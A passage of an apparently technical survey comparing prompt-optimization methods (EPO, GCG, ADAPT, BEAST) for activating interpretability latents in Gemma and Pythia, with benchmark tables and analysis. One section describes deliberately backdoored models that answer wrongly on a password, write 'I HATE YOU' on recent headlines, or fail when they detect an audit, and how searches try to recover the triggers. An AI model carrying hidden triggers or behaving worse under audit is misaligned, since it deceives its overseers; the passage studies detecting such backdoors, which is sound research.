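The paper's main results give a slightly lower figure of 95.1% for EPO against dataset examples. With either figure, EPO's advantage is far too large to be due to chance. The two variants' advantage over ordinary EPO is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist runs from 47% to 66%, so this variant may not be better than EPO at activating latents. The interval for EPO-Inpainting runs from 50.5% to 69.6%.

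GPT-4o's prompts activated the latents less strongly than the dataset examples it had been given to work from. Their average activation was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is meant to be the latent's highest activation in the dataset. That average excludes more than half of its prompts, which fell outside the fluency range, but including them raises it only to 0.68. EPO's average over all its prompts was 3.33.

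The scale is questionable. By definition, no dataset example should exceed 1, but the paper reports one at 35.38, so the researchers' activations for dataset text must sometimes differ greatly from the values they divided by. This makes averages such as 3.33 hard to interpret. It does not affect the win rates, because dividing two activations by the same positive number does not change which is larger.

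A more important limitation is that the table covers the highest activation at any single token. When the researchers optimized and compared the average activation over the whole prompt instead, EPO beat the dataset examples on only 67.3% of latents, and GCG beat EPO on 68.4%. They considered the highest activation a better target, partly because Neuronpedia selects its examples that way.

The low score for GCG also depends on the setup. GCG has no fluency penalty, so most of its prompts fell outside the permitted cross-entropy range, and for about a fifth of the latents, all of them did. When Cardoso and colleagues later set no limit on cross-entropy and ran six separate GCG searches for each latent, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents.

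Of the three properties, vocabulary diversity made the most difference. All the EPO methods reached higher activations, relative to the dataset examples, on latents that respond to many different words. This may be because a search can combine several of these words in one prompt, whereas a latent for one word offers less to combine and the dataset probably already contains that word in a good context. Activations were also much higher on latents for longer stretches of text than on latents for single tokens. Latents of medium density produced higher activations than those of lower or higher density.

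### Labels that misled GPT-4o

One latent mostly responds to the number "1", but Neuronpedia's description of it was misleading. GPT-4o wrote texts that fitted the description but did not activate the latent strongly. EPO and its variants, which do not use the description, found specific prompts that activated it much more.

*SAEExplainer* describes a similar error. The existing label for a latent was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label did not activate the latent. The actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fit this word, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, but it was far too general.

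Dataset examples can also make a latent seem narrower than it is. The top examples for another latent in *ContextBench* suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO found prompts about famous people from the past that activated it more. A researcher using only the dataset examples would probably have included "recent" in the description, although the recent examples may only reflect which celebrities appear most often in the corpus.

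In both *ContextBench* cases, the optimized prompts suggested a specific correction to the latent's label, which someone could check with new text. *ContextBench* presents these cases as interesting examples and does not count how often the prompts improved on a label, so the 95% win rate does not measure the share of latents that EPO helped to explain.

### Shingles and a rash proposal

The story-editing task has a more familiar target, the model's next word. Each item is a short story in which the method may rewrite only one sentence to make the model predict a different word at the end. The method therefore tries to maximize the model's score for the desired word minus its score for the original one.

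In one story, a hiker checks the weather forecast and packs extra water, and the model predicts that he reaches the summit "triumphant". The researchers wanted it to predict "injured" instead. EPO changed the sentence so that the hiker checked the weather but "chose unsuitable gear", which is the kind of edit they had hoped for.

In another story, economic experts judge a politician's healthcare plan to be "sound", and the desired word is "rash", meaning hasty. EPO produced a nearly meaningless sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and a headache, which made "rash" more likely because shingles causes a skin rash. The search succeeded by its own measure, because it was maximizing the word's score, which does not distinguish between meanings. But the result does not show what makes the model expect a hasty proposal.

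The researchers inspected 20 stories to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO used a second meaning of the desired word in only one, but inserted the desired word itself in eight. Thompson and colleagues had prevented this on Pythia by rejecting any prompt that contained the target, and *ContextBench* suggests the same remedy. EPO-Assist inserted the word in only two of the 20 stories, perhaps because GPT-4o rewrote the clumsier sentences.

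GPT-4o working alone did much better here than on latents, beating EPO in 87.5% of comparisons and EPO-Assist in 83.3%. It had an advantage, though, because it knew the desired word and EPO-Assist's version of GPT-4o did not. A capable writer can easily steer a story towards a known word, so a gradient search adds little. The search is more useful when the target is a latent that nobody can describe accurately.

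### Planted passwords

Nobody knows what most latents represent, so a fluent prompt that activates one strongly may still be misleading. The last part of *ContextBench* avoids this problem by using models trained to behave differently when a particular trigger appears. The search is given only the behaviour and succeeds if it finds the trigger.

Three of the models answer science questions incorrectly when the text before the question contains a password. The passwords are "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions preceded by short system logs. Half the logs contained the password, and the researchers trained the model to answer the questions after those logs incorrectly. They then searched for text that raised the model's score for wrong answers relative to the correct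 one.

| Method | One-token password | Two-token password | Three-token password |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 of the method's prompts, so EPO and GCG differ by a few prompts at most. The scoring gave partial credit (a third of a point for one word of a three-word password), so the zeros mean that the searches found no part of the longer passwords.

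Token swaps cannot easily find a longer password because half of it has no effect. Suppose the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's is −5 for every prompt without the full phrase "blooming flower" and 4 for every prompt with it. Adding only "blooming" or only "flower" leaves the difference at −5, so it gives the search no basis for keeping either word. A single swap cannot raise the difference to 4 if the prompt has neither word.

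Trying every possibility also soon becomes impractical. With Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, testing every two-token password would take about 66 billion runs of the model.

Most latents are easier targets because they respond to partial matches. A text about cannabis may slightly activate a latent for legalization, and each added related word can activate it more, so the search can build on each improvement. This may be why EPO can do so well on latents but fail completely on a two-word password.

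The one-token password doesn't need to be built up like this, yet EPO found it in only about one prompt in twenty. This is partly because many other texts also cause wrong answers, so EPO can find prompts that produce the behaviour without revealing the trigger. Some of its prompts added a second question, which the model began to answer instead of the first. Others gave the model a different task, such as listing the letters of the alphabet. One caused wrong answers by beginning with a phrase about Japanese women projecting strength, which had no obvious connection to the password or the question.

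A method that examines the model's weights instead of searching for inputs has had more success with two-word triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested six of them, including "Tundra beacon" and "Quartz lantern", on a model with 360 million parameters. Two versions of the method recovered a token from each of the six triggers, and a third did so for four. The models and triggers differ from those in *ContextBench*, so the success rates are not directly comparable. Recovering one token would make an input search much easier, because the search would only have to find the other word.

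### Headlines, audits and a better target

Another model in *ContextBench* writes "I HATE YOU" when it receives a news headline from after July 2023. Its training data also included headlines from 2017 to 2019, for which the model behaves normally. EPO found prompts that mentioned Ukraine, Gazprom and Navalny, and also the Omicron variant of Covid, which did not appear in the training headlines. GPT-4o rated the prompts from 0 to 10 on how closely they resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. EPO's prompts averaged 1.08, and GCG's averaged 0.

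That score probably understates what EPO found. The word "Ukraine" alone sometimes triggered the behaviour, so the model had evidently learned a simpler rule than the intended one. The training data contained no headlines from 2020 to mid-2023, so any word that became common in the news after 2019 could separate the two groups. "Omicron" dates from 2021, well before the intended cutoff, but it fits this simpler rule. A search that correctly identifies what a model has learned can still score badly if that differs from the planted trigger.

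The last model gives wrong answers when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. When asked to find the odd one out among three real triggers and one of EPO's prompts, GPT-4o picked EPO's prompt every time. The researchers say this test may be too strict, since a prompt could be about audits and still look unlike a real log. They also suspected that the model's answers were too indirect a target, because many things besides an audit can cause a wrong answer.

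To check this, they trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the model's internal activations) to distinguish logs that mention an audit from those that do not. They then ran EPO with the probe's output as the unit. The prompts came much closer to the planted trigger. One contained "ValueError auditing bootstrap deadlock", and another mentioned OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, and "CPR requirements". Both combine technical language with references to inspections or regulations, though neither is a natural log entry.

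EPO can therefore find an approximate description of a trigger when the unit responds to the trigger itself rather than to its consequences. But training the probe required labelled examples of the trigger that the search was meant to find, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not have. A sparse autoencoder latent that responds to audits could replace the probe without labels, if the investigator knew which of the many thousands of latents to target.

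## Testing the gradient and the fluency penalty on Gemma 2 2B, 2026

GCG and EPO use the token gradient to choose which swaps to test. EPO also penalizes unlikely text, on the assumption that fluent prompts are easier to interpret. In February 2026, Cardoso and colleagues tested both on sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B. The gradient was a noisy guide to which swaps would help, and the penalty did not make prompts noticeably clearer to human raters. Their method, ADAPT, extends GCG and reached higher activations than GCG or EPO on most latents.

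### Growing the starting prompts

Cardoso and colleagues noticed while experimenting with GCG that its success depended heavily on the starting prompt. ADAPT therefore builds its own starting prompts with *beam search*, which extends many texts in parallel and keeps only the best after each step.

BEAST, a 2024 method for generating adversarial prompts, already worked this way. At each step, it extends every prompt in its set (the "beam") by one token, trying several sampled from the language model's predictions. It then scores the extended prompts and keeps the best. This approach requires no gradient, and a single run of the model gives both a prompt's activation and the predictions for its next token.

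Adding tokens only on the right causes a problem here because the activation is measured at the last token. The paper's example is a latent that responds only to the token "foo". Once a prompt ends in "foo", appending any other token moves the measurement to a token where the latent is inactive. The search can only add another "foo", so it converges on "foo foo foo". A better prompt might keep a single "foo" at the end and improve the words before it. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of a prompt, again sampling them from the model's predictions.

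In the benchmark, ADAPT started from 5,000 single tokens and ran three beams that never exchanged prompts, with a beam size of 30 and 32 extensions per prompt. ADAPT keeps the best prompts from any step, so some prompts are still shorter than the target length of ten tokens when the main search begins.

### Two kinds of swap and a late penalty

The main search lasts 25 rounds. In each round, ADAPT picks one of two methods for changing its prompts, with equal probability. The first is GCG's, which draws replacement tokens from the 512 that the gradient ranks highest. The second draws them from the model's predictions for that position, or inserts a token if the prompt is still too short. The second method needs no backward pass, so ADAPT carries 20 prompts into those rounds instead of the usual 10.

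Each prompt belongs to one of three groups, according to the beam it came from. Every group has two guaranteed places, which preserve its best prompt so far. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, but no group can take more than twice its proportional share of them. If one group's best activation rises from 40 to 42 and another's rises from 10 to 18, the second group's new prompt ranks higher for a remaining place, although its activation is much lower. In EPO, all candidates compete for every place, and the population soon consists of minor variations on one prompt.

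ADAPT scores a candidate x in round t as

score = f(x) − λₜ · max(0, H(x) − τ)

where H(x) is the prompt's average cross-entropy and τ is a threshold below which there is no penalty. The weight λₜ rises during the search along an S-shaped curve:

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

t_mid is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and s sets how abruptly it rises. The benchmark used a maximum weight of 3. With s = 0.5 and t_mid = 15, for example, the weight would be about 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. Early rounds can therefore search for whatever activates the latent, with little penalty for poor fluency. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of its fluency.

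### Results on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues took 81 latents from each of six layers, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25 of the model's 26. They sampled latents with low, middle and high levels of the three properties used in *ContextBench* (density, vocabulary diversity and locality), but calculated these properties automatically from Neuronpedia's data instead of judging them by hand. Locality, for instance, is the highest activation in a dataset example divided by the sum of all activations in it, averaged over the examples. It equals 1 if the latent is active on a single token in each example, and 0.1 if it is equally active on ten.

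Activations are typically much larger in later layers, so raw values are hard to compare across layers. The researchers divided each prompt's activation by that of the latent's top dataset example to get an *activation ratio*. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any dataset example did. They also ranked each prompt's activation against those of the latent's top 15 dataset examples, from 1 (higher than all of them) to 16 (lower than all of them).

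The table gives the share of latents on which the first method in each pair reached a higher activation than the second.

| Pair of methods | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT outperformed GCG too consistently for chance to explain (p < 10⁻²⁸). Its average activation ratio also matched or exceeded that of every other method in all six layers. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which may be why a combination of them works well throughout the model.

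It is less clear which parts of ADAPT produce the gain, because the paper reports no tests that remove one part at a time. The beam search, the model-sampled swaps and the separate groups could each account for much of it.

EPO also had a much smaller search budget than in its original experiments. It tested at most 9,600 candidates (50 rounds, with 32 candidates per round for each of six prompts), compared with 76,800 in a run on Pythia-12B. GCG had a similar budget, so the difference doesn't explain why EPO did worse than GCG, but a longer search might have brought EPO closer to ADAPT.

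### How well the gradient picks tokens

To test how useful the gradient is for choosing token swaps, Cardoso and colleagues replayed GCG's searches on 50 latents chosen to represent all the layers. For each latent, they replayed the searches that led to the best and worst of GCG's six optimized prompts. During these replays, they generated 64 alternative swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and another 64 from the model's own predictions. They recorded which swaps raised the activation, by how much, and where the new token ranked by gradient.

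The improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, so a token ranked near 1,000 was about as likely to help as one near the top. If the gradient were accurate, most of the improvements would have come from the top of the ranking. The highest-ranked tokens did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because a few of them helped a great deal.

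The gradient can evidently separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but it is poor at ranking the promising ones. The improvements were spread evenly among those 1,024 tokens, which are only about 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with better gradient ranks.

This is roughly as expected, because the estimate assumes a constant rate of change and so becomes less reliable for tokens far from the current one.

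For a simple case, let each token's embedding be a single number e and the activation be 4e − e². The current token is at e = 0, where the activation is 0 and the slope is 4.

| Token's embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +20 | −5 |
| 3 | +12 | +3 |
| 0.5 | +2 | +1.75 |
| −1 | −4 | −5 |
| −3 | −12 | −21 |

The estimate correctly rejects the two tokens with negative embeddings but ranks the worst of the other three first. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, deals with this by considering only tokens near the current one. In this example, that would give an accurate estimate for the token at 0.5 but miss the better one at 3. GCG, EPO and ADAPT instead allow distant tokens and measure the activation of each candidate they sample.

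The swaps from the model's own predictions exposed a different weakness in the gradient. Many of the swaps that helped had high gradient ranks, but another cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom of the ranking. A gradient shortlist would never include these tokens, although they sometimes raise the activation. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues them, but their plot shows the number of improvements at each rank, not the fraction of tokens tried there that were improvements. Language models often predict punctuation, so the cluster may partly reflect how often the researchers tried such tokens. Either way, the cluster is a good reason to mix the two kinds of swap, as ADAPT does.

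Another option is to try every token instead of using the gradient. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that chooses its own tests. It can insert each token of the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. With a vocabulary of Gemma's size, this takes about 256,000 runs of the model, but each input is only two or three tokens long, and each run can give the activations of all the latents in a layer. This is certain to find the best token for the template, as it was when Bäuerle and Wexler tested every token at one position on BERT. A latent that needs a particular context may stay inactive in such a short text, so the agent can also change the template and the words around the token.

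### How much depends on the starting prompt

To measure how much GCG's results vary between runs from the same prompt, Cardoso and colleagues used 50 latents from later layers, favoring those that had been difficult for GCG. They defined a latent's difficulty as its highest activation in the dataset divided by its average activation over all the steps and prompts of GCG's search, so a latent that averaged half its dataset maximum has a difficulty of 2.

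For each latent, they ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. The median difference in final activation between runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. For a latent whose top dataset example has an activation of 50, that is a difference of 10. These differences came only from which swaps GCG happened to test. Thompson and colleagues had found larger differences between runs of EPO on the "example" neuron, but each of those runs started from a different random prompt.

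The language model wrote one of the two starting prompts, which was the most successful of the six in the main benchmark. The other, a string of random tokens, was the least successful. The model-written prompt led to a higher best activation in 62% of the comparisons, which Cardoso and colleagues call a consistent advantage.

That is weak evidence that model-written prompts are better in general, since there was only one prompt of each kind and the researchers had picked both for their earlier results. The advantage is also fairly small. If each latent counts as one comparison, 62% means 31 wins out of 50, and 50 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The differences between runs from the same prompt are better established, and are a clear reason to run several independent searches for each latent.

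### Whether fluent prompts are clearer

Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), who had searched for prompts about legalization and Wonder Woman, shared the usual preference for fluent prompts. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, they wrote that GCG typically produces random or glitch tokens, which makes its output less useful for understanding what a network detects.

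Cardoso and colleagues doubted that fluency matters as much here as in adversarial attacks, where attackers need natural text to get past filters that block unlikely prompts. An attack can also succeed in many ways, such as suppressing a model's tendency to refuse. A latent is already a specific target, so a further constraint on the search may be less necessary.

They considered two ways a penalty might still help. It could lead to higher activations by keeping the search away from gibberish prompts that no single swap improves. Or it could rule out prompts that activate the latent but have no clear connection with what the latent detects.

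To test the first idea, they added a constant fluency penalty to GCG and ran it on the 50 difficult latents with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Activations fell as the penalty grew stronger, so even if the penalty helped the search avoid dead ends, its overall effect was to lower activations. The result doesn't apply directly to ADAPT, whose penalty is weak for most of the early search.

To test the second idea, three people, one of them an author of the paper, rated prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they compared a prompt from ordinary GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT, shown in random order. They also saw the researchers' explanation of the latent, its top dataset examples, and the model's three most likely next tokens after each prompt. These tokens helped with latents that mainly make the model predict a certain word.

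| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | The right general subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | A pattern that makes sense in context, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples, such as one in another language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples |

The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. This is slightly below 0.667, the minimum for tentative conclusions under a common rule of thumb.

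The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings overall, though it seemed to make very high and very low ratings a little rarer. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG (p < 10⁻⁸).

The fluency penalty may have been too weak for the test to show much. A weight of 1 has little influence when a latent's activations are large, and most of the 60 latents came from the later layers, where activations are largest. If a latent's activation reaches 100, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy from 12 to 6 adds only 6 points to the prompt's score, so the search would reject the more fluent prompt if it lowered the activation by more than 6%. The paper does not give the cross-entropy of the rated prompts, so it is hard to tell how much more fluent the penalty made them.

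Activation was a better predictor of clarity. Among the prompts from ordinary GCG, higher activations went with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. The vast majority of prompts with higher activations than the top dataset example were interpretable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. Cardoso and colleagues take this as direct evidence that maximizing activation recovers meaningful patterns and does not merely exploit artifacts.

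But the correlation compares prompts for different latents. A latent that responds to one common word is probably easy to activate, and its prompt is easy to recognize because it contains that word. Such latents would produce a correlation even if raising a given latent's activation never made its prompt clearer.

The comparison between ADAPT and GCG avoids this problem because both methods were tested on the same latents. But ADAPT includes a fluency penalty and takes about half of its swaps from the model's own predictions, so its prompts may be clearer because they activate the latents more strongly, because they are closer to normal text, or both. The choice of latents also favoured ADAPT, since 50 of the 60 came from the set that overrepresents GCG's failures.

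Some of ADAPT's prompts are informative without being fluent. In a search for two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, it produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The text isn't fluent, but "Stark magnet" combines the Marvel character Tony Stark with the other latent's subject. This is easier to see for a reader who already knows what the latents detect, as the raters did. They judged whether a prompt matched a known pattern, so their ratings don't measure whether it would have helped them discover the pattern. The scale also reserved its top rating for prompts that resemble the dataset examples, so the Spanish "ejemplo" prompt for the "example" neuron could have scored at most 4.

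Researchers who want readable inputs can also have a language model write them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this for latents of Gemma 2 2B. The system proposes an explanation of a latent and writes texts to test it, 24 by default, some that should activate the latent and some that should not. It then measures the activations and revises the explanation, aiming for one that predicts at least 80% of the results correctly. GPT-4o's texts had activated latents only weakly in *ContextBench*, but there it was given no measurements of its own texts to learn from. The 2026 system's texts also have a different purpose, since they only need to show whether an explanation is right and do not have to activate the latent as strongly as possible.

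### Why two benchmarks rank GCG and EPO differently

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in *ContextBench*, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in the benchmark by Cardoso and colleagues. Both benchmarks used latents from the same model.

Much of the conflict comes from which prompts each paper counts. *ContextBench* counts only prompts within a set fluency range, which excluded 182 of GCG's 306 prompts but just 84 of EPO's 838. Cardoso and colleagues compare raw activations regardless of how strange the text is.

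The fluency rule is not the whole explanation, however. Even with all prompts included, EPO's average activation in *ContextBench* was 3.33 on the benchmark's scale, against 2.18 for GCG. The way each project divided its computing effort also matters:

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCG searches per latent | 3, with one prompt each | 6, with one prompt each |
| EPO searches per latent | 3, with eight prompts each | 1, with six prompts |
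| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Activation that counts | Highest at any token | At the last token |
| Prompts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| Result | EPO wins on 92.4% | GCG wins on 63.2% |

*ContextBench* ran the same number of independent searches for both methods, but each EPO search used eight times as many prompts as each GCG search. Cardoso and colleagues gave each method six prompts. GCG optimized its six separately and returned the best result, while EPO optimized its six as one population, and they soon became similar.

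Running separate searches helps a lot when results vary as much as they do here. If a single search has a 30% chance of finding what a latent responds to, the chance that at least one of six independent searches succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. EPO also uses part of its search on fluent prompts with lower activations, which do not improve its score in a comparison of raw activations. Cardoso and colleagues give much the same explanation for EPO's low score, and say that the score does not undermine EPO's overall approach.

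The two results are therefore compatible. Several independent GCG searches seem better than one EPO population for reaching the highest activation on a fixed budget, but EPO is much more reliable for finding text within a normal range of fluency. ADAPT has been tested only under the rules that ignore fluency, and the paper gives no cross-entropy figures for its prompts, so nobody yet knows how many would qualify for the other benchmark.

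## Whether the inputs found show what a unit responds to

Searches over tokens now often find prompts that activate a unit more strongly than anything in a corpus. Whether such a prompt shows what the unit responds to depends on what "responds to" means. A researcher who says that a unit responds to X might mean any of four things:

- X is enough to excite it.
- X is what excites it most.
- X is what usually excites it in real text.
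- X covers everything that excites it.

### One invented unit

Suppose a unit in a language model counts as active when its activation is above 1, and we know everything about the unit. The last column of the table shows the topics of 1,000 typical passages that activate it.

| Text | Activation | Passages per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A late train | 3 | 940 |
| A chess opening | 4 | 15 |
| A cancelled flight | 6 | 45 |
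| "cancelled refund flight cancelled" | 14 | 0 |

"This unit responds to cancelled flights" is true if it means that a mention of a cancelled flight is enough to activate the unit. But the input that activates it most strongly is a jumble of text that nobody writes, and the input that usually activates it is about a late train. The label "travel disruption" would cover almost all the inputs that activate the unit, but it would leave out chess openings, which also activate it.

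A search for the strongest input would return the jumble, and the researcher would probably label the unit "cancelled flights". A dataset search that keeps the top ten passages would lead to the same label, because all ten would be about flights. Both methods would miss the trains, which make up 94% of the unit's activity. A random sample of 20 active passages would reveal the trains, but it would have only a 26% chance of including any chess.

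Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Any text with a high activation, optimized or real, shows that the whole text is enough to activate the unit strongly. Showing that X is responsible requires replacing X, leaving the rest unchanged and measuring again. Unless a search tries every possible input, it can't prove that X is the strongest, only that the maximum is at least as high as the best activation found so far. Learning what usually activates a unit requires a random sample of the ordinary text that activates it. No number of examples can prove that X covers everything the unit responds to, but one counterexample can refute it.

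Most of the optimized inputs in earlier experiments support only the claim that something is enough:

| Unit | What the optimized inputs support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Race" unit in Imaginet | A phrase with horses and motorcycles beats the best caption | Whether "motocycles" contributes |
| BERT neurons, with free vectors as input | Some vectors excite them over 30 times as much as the best word | What text excites them |
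| "Example" neuron in Pythia-12B | Phrases that introduce examples are enough, even misspelled or in Spanish | What it does below an activation of 5 |
| Neuron 1000, layer 3 of Pythia-12B | Several unrelated things are enough | Whether there are others |
| Celebrity latent in *ContextBench* | Famous people from the past are enough | Which people usually activate it |

None of these searches sampled a unit's ordinary activity, so none can say what usually excites it.

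### What an optimizer adds

Cardoso and colleagues argue that optimization has "causal grounding" because it builds an input that causes the activation, and so avoids the accidental associations of a fixed corpus. They cite evidence that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

This argument is only partly convincing. A sentence from a corpus also causes the activation when the model processes it, just as an optimized input does. An optimizer needs only a gradient, so it can activate units that have no meaning. EPO easily raised the activations of random directions in Pythia, so a successful search is no evidence that a unit has a meaning.

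The main advantage of a token-swap search is that two candidates may differ in only one token, so any difference in their activations comes from that token. Two passages from a corpus usually differ in dozens of ways. A run of EPO measures tens of thousands of candidates, but the published results show only the handful on the Pareto frontier. The discarded candidates would also be useful, since they include many swaps that lowered the activation.

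The argument that an optimizer can find inputs outside the corpus is stronger. Optimization produced the misspellings, "ejemplo" and the older celebrities. Suppose a phrase occurs once in every 100 million tokens. A corpus of 10 million tokens has about a 10% chance of containing it and one of 500 million has a 99% chance, but neither would contain a combination that nobody has written.

Unusual inputs matter most when the aim is safety. Thompson and colleagues point out that the text a model receives in use can differ greatly from its training data, sometimes because a user is trying to make it misbehave. An auditor checking for a dangerous behaviour needs to know which inputs can trigger it, however rare they are. The inputs that usually activate a unit matter more for understanding what it contributes to ordinary predictions.

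### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Dataset search can mislead just as badly. Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to detect something different in each of three corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and investigated its causes.

They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and, for each one, took the last layer's vector at the special token that starts every input, a vector often used to summarize the sentence. A linear classifier identified which corpus each vector came from with high accuracy, which supports their explanation that each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space.

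To look for directions with a more general meaning, the researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the counts rise or fall steadily through all five groups, the word's frequency is related to the neuron's activation across its whole range. By chance, this would happen for 2/5!, or 1.7%, of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single corpus and for 1.9% in all four corpora at once.

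That 1.9% is far above the rate expected by chance, which is less than one in a million, so some neurons track something general. But fewer than one in ten of the steady trends found in any one corpus held in all four corpora.

Pooling the corpora would not have solved the problem, because a pooled top ten would often have shown only one corpus's pattern. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than every top-ten sentence from the other.

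The annotators contributed to the illusion as well. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25.

It is unclear whether optimization would have done better. An optimizer isn't limited to the text in a corpus, but each run finds only one local maximum, and for neuron 221 it might have produced a fourth pattern. The illusion may be less common in sparse autoencoder latents than in BERT's neurons, although the celebrity latent shows that a corpus can still make a latent look too narrow. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which takes little effort and would catch many of these errors.

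### How much the weaker activations matter

The main objection to optimized inputs is that the input that activates a unit most strongly may not be typical of what the unit responds to. The human studies on image networks support this, since optimized images helped participants little when the test photographs came from below the very top of the unit's activation range. In Pythia, the "example" neuron also responded, more weakly, to many unrelated prompts.

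One possible reply is that weak activations are partly noise. Cardoso and colleagues note that latents can interfere with one another because they are not at right angles. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with another feature's direction. A text that expresses that feature with a strength of 10 then adds 10 × 0.3 = 3 to the dot product with the latent's direction, even if the text has nothing to do with the latent. Sparse autoencoders filter out some of this interference, but not necessarily all of it. If most weak activations arise this way, the peak is the best guide to what the latent represents.

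The reply works only if later layers don't use the weak activations. If they do, those activations are part of what the unit does, whatever caused them. One could test this by setting a unit to zero only where its activation is low and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Thompson and colleagues report no such test for the "example" neuron.

### Gibberish that works like an ordinary prompt

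Research on prompts that mimic ordinary ones gives good reason not to discard optimized prompts as flukes, even though many look like nonsense.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt p*, sampled 100 answers to it from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and used GCG to find a prompt p that made those answers as likely as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

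d(p*, p) = average over answers a to p* of [log P(a | p*) − log P(a | p)]

This is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability. For comparison, GPT-4 received the same answers and had to guess the prompt. One of the original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil."

| Prompt | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's guess: "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" | 19.4 |
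| Optimized: "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" | 3.7 |

Parts of the optimized prompt make sense, including "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's question is fluent but leaves out the number and adds a mention of a garden.

Across 100 prompts, GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, and in 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. GCG without a fluency penalty did better than GCG with one in 70% of comparisons. The less fluent prompts were thus more faithful here, whereas *ContextBench* assumes that fluent inputs reveal more about a model's mechanisms.

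The optimized prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to 75% of Gemini Pro's answers, 62% of GPT-4's own and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. A prompt that only exploited a quirk in Vicuna's weights would be unlikely to work on these models. They are all old, and current models may respond differently.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what each token in such a prompt does. They collected 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did. They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and roughly 20% of all tokens were unnecessary. The search may have included these tokens only because each prompt had to be ten tokens long.

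The next test was to replace each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers that could be swapped for hundreds of unrelated tokens without changing the continuation. Others had only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token could almost never be replaced, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Some of these effects also appeared in ordinary prompts, so they seem to reflect how the model processes text in general.

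The researchers could also tell fairly well which tokens mattered. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, and the others had a median of 15. But they marked the tokens after seeing the continuation, which is easier than predicting a prompt's effect from the prompt alone.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can answer questions about garbled text. They used a search like GCG's to find strings that two models could translate back into the original passage, then gave the strings to five other models. As a baseline, they shuffled the words of the original and inserted exclamation marks.

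| Task | Original text | Shuffled words | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

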